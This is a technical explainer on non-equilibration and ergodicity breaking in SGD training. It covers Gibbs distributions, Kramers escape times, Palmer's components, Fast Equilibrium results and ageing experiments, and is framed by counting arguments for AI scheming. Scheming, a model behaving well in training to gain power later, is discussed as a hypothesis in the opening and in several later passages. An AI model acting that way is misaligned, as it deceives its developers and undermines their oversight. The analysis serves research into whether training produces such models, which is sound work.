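# Non-equilibration and ergodicity breaking in finite neural network training runs

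## What would it mean for a training run to reach equilibrium?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. A training run starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The run stops after a fixed number of steps, and its weights at that point are the final model. The concept of equilibrium from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that uses probability to describe systems with very many parts, also applies to training. A run has reached equilibrium when the probability of finding it at any given weights no longer changes with further training and no longer depends on the starting weights. Non-equilibration is the failure to reach equilibrium. Ergodicity breaking is the confinement of a run to part of the space of possible weights, either permanently or for longer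 than the run lasts.

The question matters to AI safety because of one kind of argument. Scheming means behaving well in training in order to gain power later for goals the developers did not intend. A counting argument for scheming starts from the claim that schemers make up a large share, by number or by volume, of the models that would do well in training, and infers that training is likely to produce one. The step from "a large share" to "likely" needs a probability measure, a rule that assigns a probability to every set of possible models. Many such rules exist and they can disagree wildly about how large the schemers' share is. If training runs reached equilibrium, the physics would supply the measure and nobody would have to pick one. (How much of the argument survives without it is in dispute.)

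### Weights, loss and chance

The full list of a network's weights, w, is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, which can mean billions of dimensions. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network with weights w does on the training examples. If we treat the loss as a height, training is a descent through a landscape.

The usual way down is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the program picks a random batch of examples and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little the opposite way:

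wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − η gₙ

Here gₙ is the gradient on the batch and η is the step size. Since the batch is random, gₙ equals the gradient of the full loss plus noise that averages to zero.

Chance also enters at the start, when the program draws the starting weights from a probability distribution chosen by the developer, called the initialization distribution. The developer also chooses a seed, a number that fixes this draw and every other random choice in the run. Two runs with the same seed are identical, apart from small hardware effects. Changing the seed changes the final weights, and the distribution of final weights over many seeds is a probability measure.

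In *Rapid convergence of Langevin AIS for multimodal distributions on $\mathbb{R}^d$*, Son (2026) defines the basin of a minimum as the set of starting points from which noise-free descent reaches it. The lowest points of a network's loss often form connected sets, so it makes sense to count all the starting points that lead to the same set as one basin.

### Stationary, ergodic, mixed

Suppose a developer launches a million runs with different random seeds and pauses them all after the same number of steps. Each run's weights are a point, and the million points form a cloud. One more training step moves every point and usually shifts the cloud as well. A measure is stationary if, when weights w are drawn from it and trained for one step, the new weights follow the same measure. A cloud with this distribution keeps its shape while single runs keep moving, because their movements balance.

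In an ergodic system, the average of a quantity along a single sufficiently long trajectory, here a training run, equals its average over many copies of the system (Rebenshtok and Barkai, 2008, *Weakly non-ergodic Statistical Physics*). Equivalently, any region the process can never leave has probability zero or one, so no run can stay forever in one half of the space while other runs stay in the other half.

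"Long enough" is vague in that definition, and the mixing time makes it precise. *Speeding up Langevin Dynamics by Mixing* (2023) defines the mixing time as how long a process takes, from the least favourable start, until its distribution is close to the stationary one in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An ergodic process can easily have a mixing time far longer than any computer will run, so we can conclude very little about a run of fixed length from a proof of ergodicity.

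### The ideal case

There is a case in which everything works out exactly. Replace the discrete steps of SGD by continuous descent with noise of constant strength, equal in every direction and at every point:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T) dB

B is Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter, and T is the temperature, which sets how strong the jitter is. Physicists call this overdamped Langevin dynamics. Let p(w) be the density of the cloud of runs at w. Two flows compete. Descent carries probability downhill in proportion to p∇L, while the jitter spreads it from crowded places to empty ones in proportion to T∇p. The density stops changing when the two cancel everywhere, so that T∇p = −p∇L. Dividing by pT gives ∇ log p = −∇L/T, and integrating gives

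p(w) = exp(−L(w)/T) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−L(w)/T) dw

This is the Gibbs density, also called the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution. It depends only on the loss and the temperature, not on the initialization distribution or the history of the run. Some details of the motion don't affect it either. *Optimizing the diffusion coefficient of overdamped Langevin dynamics* (2024) notes that infinitely many variants of these dynamics share the same stationary density.

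The formula also shows why a counting argument would work so well at equilibrium, where a region's probability depends on both its loss and its volume. If two wells in one dimension are equally deep but one has a quarter of the other's curvature, the flatter well has twice the probability at low temperature. If their curvatures differ by the same ratio in each of ten directions, the flatter well is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as probable.

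The ideal case depends on conditions that neural networks may not meet. Z must be finite, which requires the loss to rise far from the origin. Son assumes that the slope of the loss grows without limit there. If a valley of low loss extends to infinity, Z can diverge, and the formula then doesn't define a probability measure.

SGD also has a different kind of noise, which depends on the data and the current weights. In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) prove that SGD spends its time in the long run near different sets of critical points (places where the gradient is zero) in proportions that resemble a Gibbs distribution, with the step size acting as the temperature. The "energy" in their formula depends on both the loss and the statistics of the noise, and its lowest point need not be the lowest point of the loss.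 They illustrate the theorem with a two-variable test function that has four minima, sampling SGD 1,000 times over 20,000 steps and comparing the observed density with the predicted one.

This result is the closest thing to an equilibrium theory of SGD, and two of its assumptions are important here. The loss must grow without bound far from the origin, which a penalty on large weights can ensure. The noise must also be nonzero in every direction at every point. Random batches cannot provide this when the weights outnumber the training examples, because the noise is then a combination of at most one vector per example, which leaves some directions without any. The theorem also describes the fraction of time SGD spends in each region, whereas a developer keeps only the last point of a run. The distribution of that last point matches those fractions once the process has mixed, but can differ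 a lot before then.

The equilibrium may also not be unique. According to *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022), one cannot in general expect the dynamics of a learning algorithm to have a unique ergodic stationary measure over the weights. The paper proposes looking instead at the function the network computes, since some of its statistics may settle to the same distribution from every starting point even when the weights do not. Its main results assume that the time-averaged loss has this property. The distinction between weights and function matters for scheming because scheming depends on what a model computes, and two very different sets of weights can compute the same function.

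### Four ways to fall short

People say that a run "has not converged" or "has not equilibrated" and may mean any of four things.

The mildest is that the loss is still falling. The run has simply stopped early, and anyone can see it from the training curve.

A flat loss curve doesn't show that a training run has reached equilibrium, because the distribution over weights can still be changing. Bouchaud, Cugliandolo and colleagues, in *Out of Equilibrium dynamics in Spin-Glasses and other Glassy Systems*, give the example of a magnet cooled suddenly below the temperature at which it orders. Domains of opposite magnetization form and slowly grow. The excess energy is confined to the walls between domains and soon becomes tiny, so measuring the energy alone would suggest that the magnet equilibrates quickly. Comparing its state at two different times shows that it is still reorganizing. Similarly,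 *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, a 2024 work, describes runs that find a region of low loss and then keep moving away from the origin. They do so because low-loss regions extend outward under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and the weights slowly follow them.

The third failure, in which runs are stationary inside a basin but have not mixed across basins, is harder to detect. A toy example with one weight shows why. The loss L(w) = (w² − 1)² has minima at −1 and +1 and a hump of height 1 between them. It is symmetric, so the Gibbs density puts half its probability on each side at any temperature. If T = 0.05 and the starting weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, about 69 per cent of runs settle around +1 and the rest around −1. They stay there for a very long time, because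 the typical wait for a crossing grows exponentially with the ratio of the hump's height to the temperature, which is 20 here. Each run fluctuates steadily in its basin, with an average loss near 0.025 on both sides, and the split between the basins is steady too. Every quantity that a developer would think of plotting has stopped changing, but the split is 69 to 31 instead of the 50 to 50 of equilibrium. A second batch of runs with the initialization centred on −0.5 reveals the problem, because it reverses the split.

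Finally, the space may be permanently divided. In the toy example the division is only temporary, because the noise will eventually push a run over any finite hump. Bouchaud and colleagues note that the equilibration time of a finite system is always finite, "albeit often astronomical", but this applies to physical systems whose thermal noise acts on every part. Without noise, no run would ever cross between the two halves of the toy landscape. A permanent division can also occur without a hump. In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) find lasting dependence on the starting weights in a linear network whose loss has only one valley, once the weights outnumber the training examples.

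### Palmer's clock

In the toy example, whether a run counts as trapped depends on how long we watch it. The physicist Richard Palmer built his account of non-ergodic matter around this dependence. His *Broken ergodicity* (1982) treats a system that is non-ergodic on the time scale of an experiment as confined to one component of its state space. Stein and Newman restate his definition of a component in *A New Look at Broken Ergodicity*. Given a time scale τ and a probability p₀, a region is a component if a system inside it now has a probability greater than p₀ of staying there until time τ. Within that time, the system must also visit a representative sample of the region's states, so that it is ergodic there.

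Components therefore depend partly on the observer's choice of τ. A longer τ can merge two components without any change in the landscape, and the barriers between components need not be infinite. Stein and Newman describe the standard picture as mountainous country with lakes in the valleys, where the water level marks the highest barrier the system can cross in the time available. The level rises as T log t, so training ten times longer raises it by only about 2.3 T. In the toy example, that is a rise of 0.115, compared with a hump of height 1.

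For such systems, Palmer recommends first computing averages inside each component as if it were in equilibrium, then combining them using "occurrence probabilities", the chances that a system prepared in a given way ends up in each component. For the toy weight, the Gibbs density is a good description of each well, but the occurrence probabilities, 0.69 and 0.31, come from the initialization distribution and can't be computed from the Gibbs density. This approach seems right for training runs that settle locally and mix no further. Equilibrium physics may still describe part of the outcome, but the share of runs that ends up in each component has to be worked out from the protocol, the full set of choices a developer makes about a run.

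Stein and Newman found, in simple models of a particle wandering over random barriers, that the picture of lakes is accurate in one dimension but flawed in higher ones. In higher dimensions, the larger component the particle reaches later does not contain the smaller one it came from. They argue non-rigorously that above eight dimensions, the space at low temperature has infinitely many separate drainage systems, and two distant starting points will with high probability lead into different ones. Their models use independent random barriers, which the loss landscape of a network surely does not have, and they leave open how well such models fit real disordered systems. Still, intuitions drawn from a one-dimensional curve can be badly wrong in a space with many dimensions.

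### Weak and strong ergodicity breaking

Physicists distinguish weak from strong ergodicity breaking in two ways that don't quite match. Rebenshtok and Barkai call it strong when impassable barriers divide the state space into regions, and weak when the system can reach every region but gets stuck for periods whose average length is infinite.

The weak kind goes back to a trap model in Bouchaud (1992), *Weak ergodicity breaking and aging in disordered systems*. The system hops between traps whose lifetimes τ follow a power law, with density proportional to 1/τ¹⁺ˣ. If x is below 1, the average lifetime is infinite, and the longest stay so far takes up a sizeable part of the elapsed time. A system of age t is then most likely to be in a trap with a lifetime of about t, so it moves more slowly as it gets older. Physicists call this ageing, and laboratory samples show it too. In experiments that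 Bouchaud and colleagues review, researchers cooled a spin glass (a magnetic alloy with conflicting forces between its atoms) in a small magnetic field and waited between 300 and 30,000 seconds before switching the field off. The time the magnetization took to decay grew roughly in proportion to the wait.

The other criterion is whether the system keeps a memory of its earlier states. Let C(t₀ + t, t₀) be the correlation between the state at time t₀ and the state a further time t later, scaled so that unrelated states give zero. In *Strong ergodicity breaking in aging of mean field spin glasses*, Bernaschi, Billoire and colleagues (2019) state weak ergodicity breaking as the condition that this correlation goes to zero as t grows, for every fixed t₀. Under strong ergodicity breaking, some correlation remains forever.

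For training runs, memory of the starting point is the more useful criterion, since equilibrium was attractive because the result would not depend on the start. By this criterion, weak ergodicity breaking is almost no problem, because the system eventually loses all dependence on its starting point even though it never becomes stationary. *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (Folena and Zamponi, 2023) explains that the system would then end up on the same set of states from every start, and that one could work out this set from the geometry of the landscape without following the dynamics. There might still be something close to a single preferred measure, even though the system never reaches equilibrium.

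The evidence from spin glasses has gone against this hope. Bernaschi and colleagues simulated one model for more than 2⁶⁴ elementary updates and found correlations that levelled off above zero. A slow logarithmic decay to zero fitted much worse, with squared residuals about ten times as large, though they concede that no finite simulation can exclude a later decay. Systems of up to about 33,000 spins reached equilibrium within the simulation, but systems of 262,000 or more showed no sign of doing so.

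Folena and Zamponi studied plain gradient descent from a random start in a family of infinitely large spin glasses, a process they liken to training deep networks. In these systems too, memory of the start either lasts forever or fades too slowly to observe. The states the system ends up in therefore depend on its initial condition, and the geometry of the energy landscape alone is not enough to determine them.

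## How long would it take to mix between basins?

In the toy landscape L(w) = (w² − 1)², with a hump 20 times as high as the temperature, noise would eventually carry every run over the hump. A batch of runs can't mix between basins faster than single runs cross, so the mixing time depends on how long a crossing takes.

### The escape-time law

A run that has settled at the bottom of a well can leave only by reaching the rim, where the loss is higher by ΔL. The Gibbs density describes its position inside the well, so it spends a fraction of its time of order exp(−ΔL/T) at the level of the rim. Its chance of leaving per unit time is therefore proportional to exp(−ΔL/T), and the average time before it leaves is proportional to exp(ΔL/T).

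Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, credits this relation to van 't Hoff, who proposed it for chemical reactions, and its physical justification to Arrhenius. Eyring and Kramers later worked out the factor in front of the exponential. For a single weight, with the bottom of the well at a and the top of the hump at b, their law reads

average wait ≈ 2π / √(L″(a) |L″(b)|) × exp(ΔL/T)

In the toy landscape the curvatures are 8 at the bottom and −4 at the top, so the factor in front of the exponential is about 1.1. With T = 0.05 the exponential is e²⁰, or 4.9 × 10⁸, and the average wait is about 5.4 × 10⁸ units of time. Halving the temperature squares the exponential and raises the wait to about 2.6 × 10¹⁷. In several dimensions, a broader mountain pass shortens the wait, as Berglund notes, but it matters far less than temperature because it changes only the factor in front.

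Freidlin and Wentzell reached the same exponent by another route, which carries over better to SGD. They gave every path γ through the landscape a cost,

S = ¼ ∫ |γ̇ + ∇L|² dt

and showed that at low temperature a run follows a path close to γ with probability of about exp(−S/T). A path that simply descends has γ̇ = −∇L and costs nothing. To find the cheapest way up, rewrite the integrand as |γ̇ − ∇L|² + 4 γ̇·∇L. The second term integrates to 4ΔL along any route to the rim, and the first is zero if the run climbs exactly the way it would have come down. The cheapest climb therefore costs ΔL, which again gives a wait of order exp(ΔL/T).

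This method belongs to large deviations theory, the mathematics of very rare events. It also covers noise that varies from place to place and motion that doesn't follow the slope of any fixed function. But *The Eyring-Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles* (2008) points out that it gives only the exponent, not the factor in front of the exponential.

### What plays the part of temperature in SGD

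If the noise in SGD's gradient has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point, one step with learning rate η adds random movement with variance η²σ². One unit of descent time takes 1/η steps, so the random movement over that time has variance ησ². Langevin dynamics at temperature T adds variance 2T in the same time, and equating the two gives T = ησ²/2. Averaging the gradient over a batch of b examples divides σ² by b, so under this assumption the temperature is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size.

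Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, derive the same rule, that doubling the batch size has the effect of halving the learning rate, apart from a change in the unit of time. They add that the rule fails for batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network using the averages of the current batch, because those averages add their own noise.

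The real noise is not the same everywhere, though. The 2024 analysis of SGD's long-run distribution by Azizian and colleagues takes up an experimental finding by Mori and others that the variance of the noise in deep networks is roughly proportional to the loss. A calculation with one weight shows how much this changes. If the variance at w is s²L(w), the local temperature falls as the run descends, and the cheapest climb leads to a wait of order

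(L_top / L_bottom)^(2/(ηs²))

The wait now depends on the ratio of the losses at the top of the barrier and the bottom of the basin, instead of their difference. If the loss at the top is 1, a basin with a bottom loss of 0.001 has a barrier hardly higher than one with a bottom loss of 0.1 (0.999 against 0.9), but the ratio rises from 10 to 1,000, so the wait is cubed. For a network that fits every training example exactly, L_bottom is zero and the wait is infinite. Ergodicity is then permanently broken, however low the barrier is, because the noise dies out.

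The noise is also uneven across directions. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a forum post on toy models with one or two weights, derives that near a critical point the covariance of the noise is proportional to the curvature of the loss. Steep directions therefore get a lot of noise and perfectly flat ones get none, which can hold a run in place even without a barrier. Ranking basins by barrier height can also be misleading. In the post's simulations, moving two minima further apart raised the barrier between them, yet SGD escaped more easily because the starting minimum had become sharper and therefore noisier. Above a certain learning rate, the fraction of runs still in the sharp minimum decayed exponentially, as it would with a constant chance of escape per step. Where both minima were flat to second order, no run escaped during the simulations. Batch size had a much smaller effect than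 the formula for T suggests.

The post also remarks that developers don't typically train large language models to convergence. For those models, the noise probably never disappears completely, so the infinite wait is a limiting case.

### A worked example with two basins

The law gives the waiting time for a single run. An invented example shows its effect on a population of runs. Suppose a protocol sends 70 per cent of its runs into basin A and the rest into basin B, but only 10 per cent would be in A at equilibrium. If each run in A leaves with probability k_A per step, and each run in B with probability k_B, the share p of runs in A changes by −k_A p + k_B (1 − p) per step. This share approaches k_B/(k_A + k_B) exponentially, with a relaxation time of 1/(k_A + k_B) steps.

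If the relaxation time is 10⁹ steps, an equilibrium share of 10 per cent requires k_A = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and k_B = 10⁻¹⁰, and the share in A after t steps is

p(t) = 0.1 + 0.6 exp(−t/10⁹)

After 10⁵ steps, the probability p that a run is in A is 0.69994, compared with 0.1 at equilibrium. Training ten times longer lowers it only to 0.6994, and coming within one percentage point of equilibrium takes 4.1 billion steps. For runs of 10⁵ steps, the equilibrium measure therefore underestimates the share in A by a factor of seven, while the share that started in A is off by less than 0.01 per cent.

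With a relaxation time of 10⁴ steps, the same run would end at p = 0.10003 and the starting shares would be irrelevant. If we ignore the factor in front, a relaxation time of 10⁹ steps corresponds to ΔL/T ≈ 20.7 and one of 10⁴ steps to ΔL/T ≈ 9.2, so lowering the barrier or raising the learning rate by a little over a factor of two is enough to go from no mixing to complete mixing. Partial mixing needs a barrier within a fairly narrow range of heights, because the relaxation time goes from a tenth of the run's length to ten times its length when ΔL/T rises by only 4.6. Whether networks meet such barriers in training has to be determined empirically.

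### Theorems about SGD itself

Substituting ησ²/2 for T is not enough to extend the escape-time law to SGD. The usual continuous approximations follow SGD closely over any fixed length of time, but escapes take exponentially long, and by then the approximation error may have made the result unreliable. Azizian and colleagues therefore extended Freidlin and Wentzell's method to analyze the discrete steps directly.

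Their 2024 theorem assumes that the loss grows without bound, that there is noise in every direction, that the critical points form a finite number of connected pieces, and that very large noise is very rare. Each path between pieces has an action, which measures how unlikely SGD is to follow it, and each ordered pair of pieces is assigned the smallest action of any path from the first to the second. The energy Eᵢ of piece i is the smallest total action of a tree of transitions that leads to it from all the others. For small step sizes, the long-run probability of finding SGD near piece i is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/η), up to an error in the exponent. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere, Eᵢ is 2L/σ² up to a constant, where L is the loss on the piece, and the result reduces to the Gibbs formula with T = ησ²/2.

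Two features of this theorem limit its use in a counting argument. First, it describes the distribution after a sufficiently large number of steps but doesn't give that number. Second, the error in the exponent can be made as small as one likes, but it is divided by η, so the theorem doesn't determine the relative probabilities of two basins with the same energy, even if one has a thousand times the volume of the other. Yet volume may be the main thing that separates solutions at equilibrium when they all fit the training data equally well.

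The clock came a year later. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, bound the average number of steps, τ, that SGD needs to get close to a global minimum, meaning a point where the loss is as low as it gets anywhere. Their assumptions resemble the earlier ones, and the lower bound also needs the global minimum to attract nearby runs strongly enough. For a start at x and small step sizes, they prove that

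exp((E(x) − ε)/η) ≤ average τ ≤ exp((E(x) + ε)/η)

where ε is as small as one likes and E(x) measures the obstacles that a run starting at x may face. With Gaussian noise, this is the escape-time law again, since the exponent for a single barrier is 2ΔL/(ησ²).

Some of the obstacles that slow SGD lie off the direct route to the global minimum. In the team's example, a function of two variables has three minima in a row. SGD starts near the middle one, with the global minimum on one side and a local minimum deeper than the starting one on the other. Most of the average time comes from runs that enter this deeper local minimum and have to escape. The team ran SGD 500 times at each of several step sizes η, and the logarithm of the time grew in proportion to 1/η, as predicted. A line with the theoretical slope fitted the results with an R² of 0.97, against 0.99 for a freely fitted line. The times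 fell into two clusters, which roughly matched the direct and indirect routes. The average time can therefore be very long even though some runs reach the global minimum quickly.

For a run of N steps, the bound implies that SGD can expect to clear an obstacle only if η is at least about E/ln N. With N = 10⁵ the logarithm is 11.5, and with N = 10⁷ it is 16.1. Training a hundred times longer thus compensates for a learning rate only 29 per cent lower. (This treats an asymptotic result as if it held at ordinary learning rates, which nobody has shown.)

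In the theorem, if the loss has no local minima apart from the global ones, E is zero and τ, the time to reach *any* global minimum, is no longer exponential in 1/η. Azizian and colleagues point to proofs that some networks meet this condition, for instance when a hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of training examples. But if the global minima form several separate pieces, the bound doesn't cover the time to move from one piece to another. A network can therefore find a perfect fit quickly and never mix among the perfect fits. Mixing is the relevant process for scheming, since the dispute is about which of many well-performing models training produces. The theorem's assumption of noise in every direction also fails at a perfect fit, and Azizian and colleagues leave that case to future work.

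### The Fast Equilibrium conjecture

Research on networks trained with normalization and weight decay seems to contradict this. Most modern networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. In the idealized version that theorists study, multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the network's output unchanged, so only the direction of the weight vector affects the output. Developers usually combine these layers with weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is the decay strength.

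For such networks, Li, Lyu and Arora conjectured that SGD reaches equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). This estimate comes from the time the weight vector's length takes to settle. Changing the length doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the vector and each gradient step makes the vector slightly longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. The two effects balance after about 1/(ηλ) steps, whatever the initial length. How fast the vector's direction changes depends on the effective learning rate, which is η divided by the squared length and is proportional to √(ηλ) at balance.

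The two estimates differ enormously. One experiment in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay* (Li, Wang and Yu, 2022) used a learning rate of 0.8 and a weight decay of 0.0005, so 1/(ηλ) is 2,500 steps. The classical estimate for a normalized network is exponential in 1/√(ηλ), which is 50 here. If the unknown constant in that exponent were 1, the classical mixing time would be about 5 × 10²¹ steps.

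According to the 2020 conjecture, the network's outputs reach equilibrium quickly. For any given input, the distribution of outputs over many runs should become the same whatever distribution the starting weights came from. Li, Lyu and Arora tested this by training a small network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, 500 times under each of three schedules. The schedules differed for 80 passes over the data and then had the same product ηλ. From that point, the average errors were almost identical, and the estimated differences between the distributions of predictions shrank as the number of runs grew. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, reached similar accuracy after five different random schedules. In another test, they disturbed the balance and found that the recovery time was almost proportional to 1/(ηλ).

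The same paper argues that the *weights* had not mixed. Averaging the weights of two networks from the same run raised test accuracy by 2 per cent, whereas earlier experiments had found no such gain from averaging networks with different initializations. The distance between the weights at two points in a run also kept growing with the time between them.

These tests can't show that runs cross between basins. If each schedule sent about the same share of its runs into each basin, the three groups would agree on every average even if no run ever left its first basin. A stronger test would start two groups of runs in different places. The conjecture also compares outputs one input at a time, but a disposition such as scheming is a pattern across many inputs. Two populations of networks could match on each input and still differ in which answers occur together in the same network.

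In these later proofs, the equilibrium that SGD reaches quickly is confined to one basin. Li, Wang and Yu proved a version of the conjecture for small ηλ, but they assumed that the minima form a single connected set and that the run starts near it, so there was no second basin to cross into. Li, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*, dropped the single-basin assumption, working with a continuous approximation to SGD. They proved that for almost all starting points, the distribution of the weights' direction soon comes close to a measure concentrated on the bottom of the starting basin. Each basin has its own such measure. With probability close to 1, a run stays in its basin for an exponentially long time, and the global equilibrium arrives only after that.

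Their experiment is close to the stronger test. They trained a network with 1,786 weights on 1,280 MNIST images, with η and λ both equal to 1/32, doing 15 runs from each of two random initializations. The spread within each group levelled off at a similar value, but the average distance between the groups levelled off at a much larger one. The groups had still not merged when the runs ended at 800,000 steps, nearly 800 times 1/(ηλ). They ran a similar experiment on 1,280 CIFAR-10 images for 1.28 million steps. These are tiny networks, and distance between weights is an imperfect measure, because swapping two hidden units moves the weights a long way without changing what the network computes. The experiment therefore shows two separate local equilibria in the space of weights, but not that the two groups behave differently.

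Fast Equilibrium is therefore consistent with Palmer's account of broken ergodicity. It makes one part of that account, equilibrium inside each component, more credible for normalized networks, because a run may have time to equilibrate within its basin. The shares in the two-basin example would still be 0.69994 and 0.30006.

### Cooling and freezing

So far the learning rate η has been constant, but in practice developers lower it during the run. Since the temperature T is proportional to η, this cools the run. If the chance of crossing a barrier of height ΔL is exp(−ΔL/T) per step, a run takes about e⁸, or 3,000, steps to cross one with ΔL/T = 8. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, ΔL/T is 80 and the wait is about 5 × 10³⁴ steps. A run that had been moving freely between basins is then stuck in the one it occupies.

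A gradual schedule also freezes the outcome, and does so surprisingly early. With the same barrier and a run of 10⁵ steps, we would expect about 34 crossings at a constant learning rate. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, we would expect 3.4, with fewer than one in all the steps after the first 12 per cent of the run. The higher the barrier, the earlier the freezing happens. Li, Lyu and Arora speculate that large basins contain several smaller ones that perform differently. If so, a run would settle first into a large basin and later into a smaller one inside it.

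When the learning rate of a normalized network trained with weight decay drops by a factor of 10, the effective learning rate at first drops by the same factor. The weight vector then shrinks towards its new equilibrium, and the effective rate climbs until it is only √10 times lower than before the drop. The noise therefore partly returns if training goes on long enough. But the recovery time is proportional to 1/(ηλ), so with the CIFAR-10 settings above it would grow from 2,500 steps to 25,000. Developers usually stop training soon after the last drop, when accuracy is best. According to Li, Lyu and Arora, the effective rate has not yet recovered at that point, and SGD behaves almost like noise-free descent and settles into a local basin.

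If a run stops crossing between basins before the learning rate reaches its final value, the final learning rate gives the wrong temperature for predicting which basin the run ends in, even if it mixed perfectly early on. Suppose basins A and B are alike except that A is deeper by twice the initial temperature. At the initial temperature, equilibrium puts 88 per cent of runs in A. At a tenth of that temperature, it would put all but about two runs in a billion there. But if the temperature drops suddenly and the barrier is high enough to prevent further crossings, A's share stays at 88 per cent.

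## Is a network in training stuck behind barriers?

The escape-time law can explain a run's failure to mix only if the run meets barriers, and a run can also slow down without them. Physicists who study glasses have a test that helps distinguish these two kinds of slowing.

### The two-time test

Save a network's weights at step t_w, train it for t more steps, and compute the mean squared displacement of its M weights:

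Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/M) Σᵢ [wᵢ(t_w + t) − wᵢ(t_w)]²

The waiting time t_w is the age of the run. At equilibrium, the system's statistical properties don't change over time, so Δ depends only on t, and the curves for different waiting times coincide. In an ageing system, an older run takes longer to move the same distance, so Δ also depends on t_w.

A run is not at equilibrium if the curves differ, but it may also be out of equilibrium when they coincide. In the toy landscape with two wells, a run trapped near +1 jitters around the bottom, and its displacement levels off near 0.0125 at every age. It would typically pass the test for hundreds of millions of units of time, while the split between the wells stayed at 69 to 31. Δ would climb further, to about 2, only over times long enough for crossings. A particle that diffuses freely over an endless flat plain also passes, because its displacement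 grows in proportion to t at every age, but it has no equilibrium distribution.

Ageing doesn't prove that barriers exist, either. *Universal activated aging and weak ergodicity breaking in spin and structural glasses* (2025) distinguishes two mechanisms. In Bouchaud's trap model, the system ages by hopping over barriers. In mean-field glasses, idealized models in which every part interacts with every other, the barriers are infinitely high in the limit of large systems, so the system can't cross them. It ages instead because downhill paths become scarcer as it descends.

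### The founding experiment

Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018) applied the test to four networks in *Comparing Dynamics*. These were a toy network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, a fully connected network with about 90,000 weights, a small convolutional network (a type designed for images) with about 60,000, and ResNet18, an image classifier with about 20 million. They trained the networks on standard sets of small images at a constant learning rate, in most cases continuing long after the network had classified every training image correctly. The toy network resembles one that provably has no barriers if its hidden layer is wide enough.

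All four runs began with a period in which the loss hardly changed and the displacement curves coincided. The loss then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and the networks aged as it fell. In the three networks that the team could follow far enough, the ageing stopped once the loss came close to zero. ResNet18 had not clearly reached this stage by the end of its run.

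The claim that ageing stopped depends on a correction for noise. The noise in SGD changes during training, and if it fades, older runs move less even on a flat loss landscape. Suppose the noise variance falls as one over the number of steps. Pure diffusion then gives a mean squared displacement proportional to ln(1 + t/t_w), which depends only on the ratio t/t_w. Many ageing glasses show the same dependence, but here it arises on a landscape with no features.

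Baity-Jesi and colleagues therefore divided Δ by the variance of the gradients across training examples at step t_w. This made the late curves roughly coincide, and at first they grew in proportion to t, as in ordinary diffusion. The correction is only approximate. In the invented example, the corrected Δ is t_w ln(1 + t/t_w), which is close to t only while t is much smaller than t_w. The team notes the same limitation, and the curves of some deeper networks coincided less well. "Stationary" here means stationary for fairly short t, apart from the changing strength of the noise.

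They compared the networks with the spherical 3-spin model, a mean-field glass whose energy is a sum of products of three spins with random coefficients. Its landscape is unusually well understood. Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023) explain in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* that above a threshold energy there are only saddles, with a finite fraction of directions leading down, and below it minima dominate. After sudden cooling, the glass ages as it approaches the threshold. Getting below it would take a time exponential in the number of spins.

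Training differs from this because the networks reached the bottom of their landscape within the run. With tens of thousands or millions of weights, they should have taken far too long to get there if they had needed to cross large barriers. Their displacement curves also lacked the plateau seen in the glass, which stays confined for a while before moving on. Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that over-parameterized networks, which have enough weights to fit the training data exactly in many ways, slow down because more and more directions become flat. The toy network supports this explanation, since it aged during its descent even though it supposedly has no barriers.

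They then cut the toy network's hidden layer from 10,000 neurons to 10. Its loss levelled off well above zero, and its displacement curves looked like those of a glass: curves for different ages coincided at short t and separated at longer t. The team conjectured that a phase transition separates an easy, over-parameterized phase from a hard, under-parameterized one with a rough landscape.

The speed of the descent is good evidence that no large barrier lies between a random start and *some* solution. There could still be large barriers between solutions, because a high ridge between two sets of perfect fits would not slow a run descending to either.

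### Ageing with hardly any minima

Even for under-parameterized networks, the connection between ageing and barriers is weaker than the contrast with the 10-neuron network suggests. In *Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks*, Herrera Segura, Montoya and Tapias (2022) used networks of about 70 weights whose minima other researchers had already searched for. With 1,000 training examples, those searches had found about 10 minima for one hidden layer, 1,000 for two and 10,000 for three. If ageing came from moving between traps, networks with such different numbers of minima should age quite differently.

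Networks of all three depths aged at nearly the same rate: the time a run needs to move a fixed distance grew as a power of the run's age, with much the same exponent. For larger networks on MNIST, the exponent was about 0.71, so a run ten times as old took about five times as long. A chain of three hidden layers with one neuron each slowed down in a similar way, although a day's search, which was not exhaustive, found only a single pair of minima. A rough landscape with many minima therefore doesn't seem to be necessary for ageing, and the cause of this kind of ageing remains unexplained.

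### Do over-parameterized networks age?

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, compared networks with structural glasses, such as window glass, and found no ageing in the over-parameterized phase. They trained about ten thousand networks, with six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights, to tell odd from even handwritten digits. The loss fell from about 10⁻² to about 10⁻¹⁰ as network size passed roughly 0.18 weights per training image, which they took as the border between the under- and over-parameterized phases.

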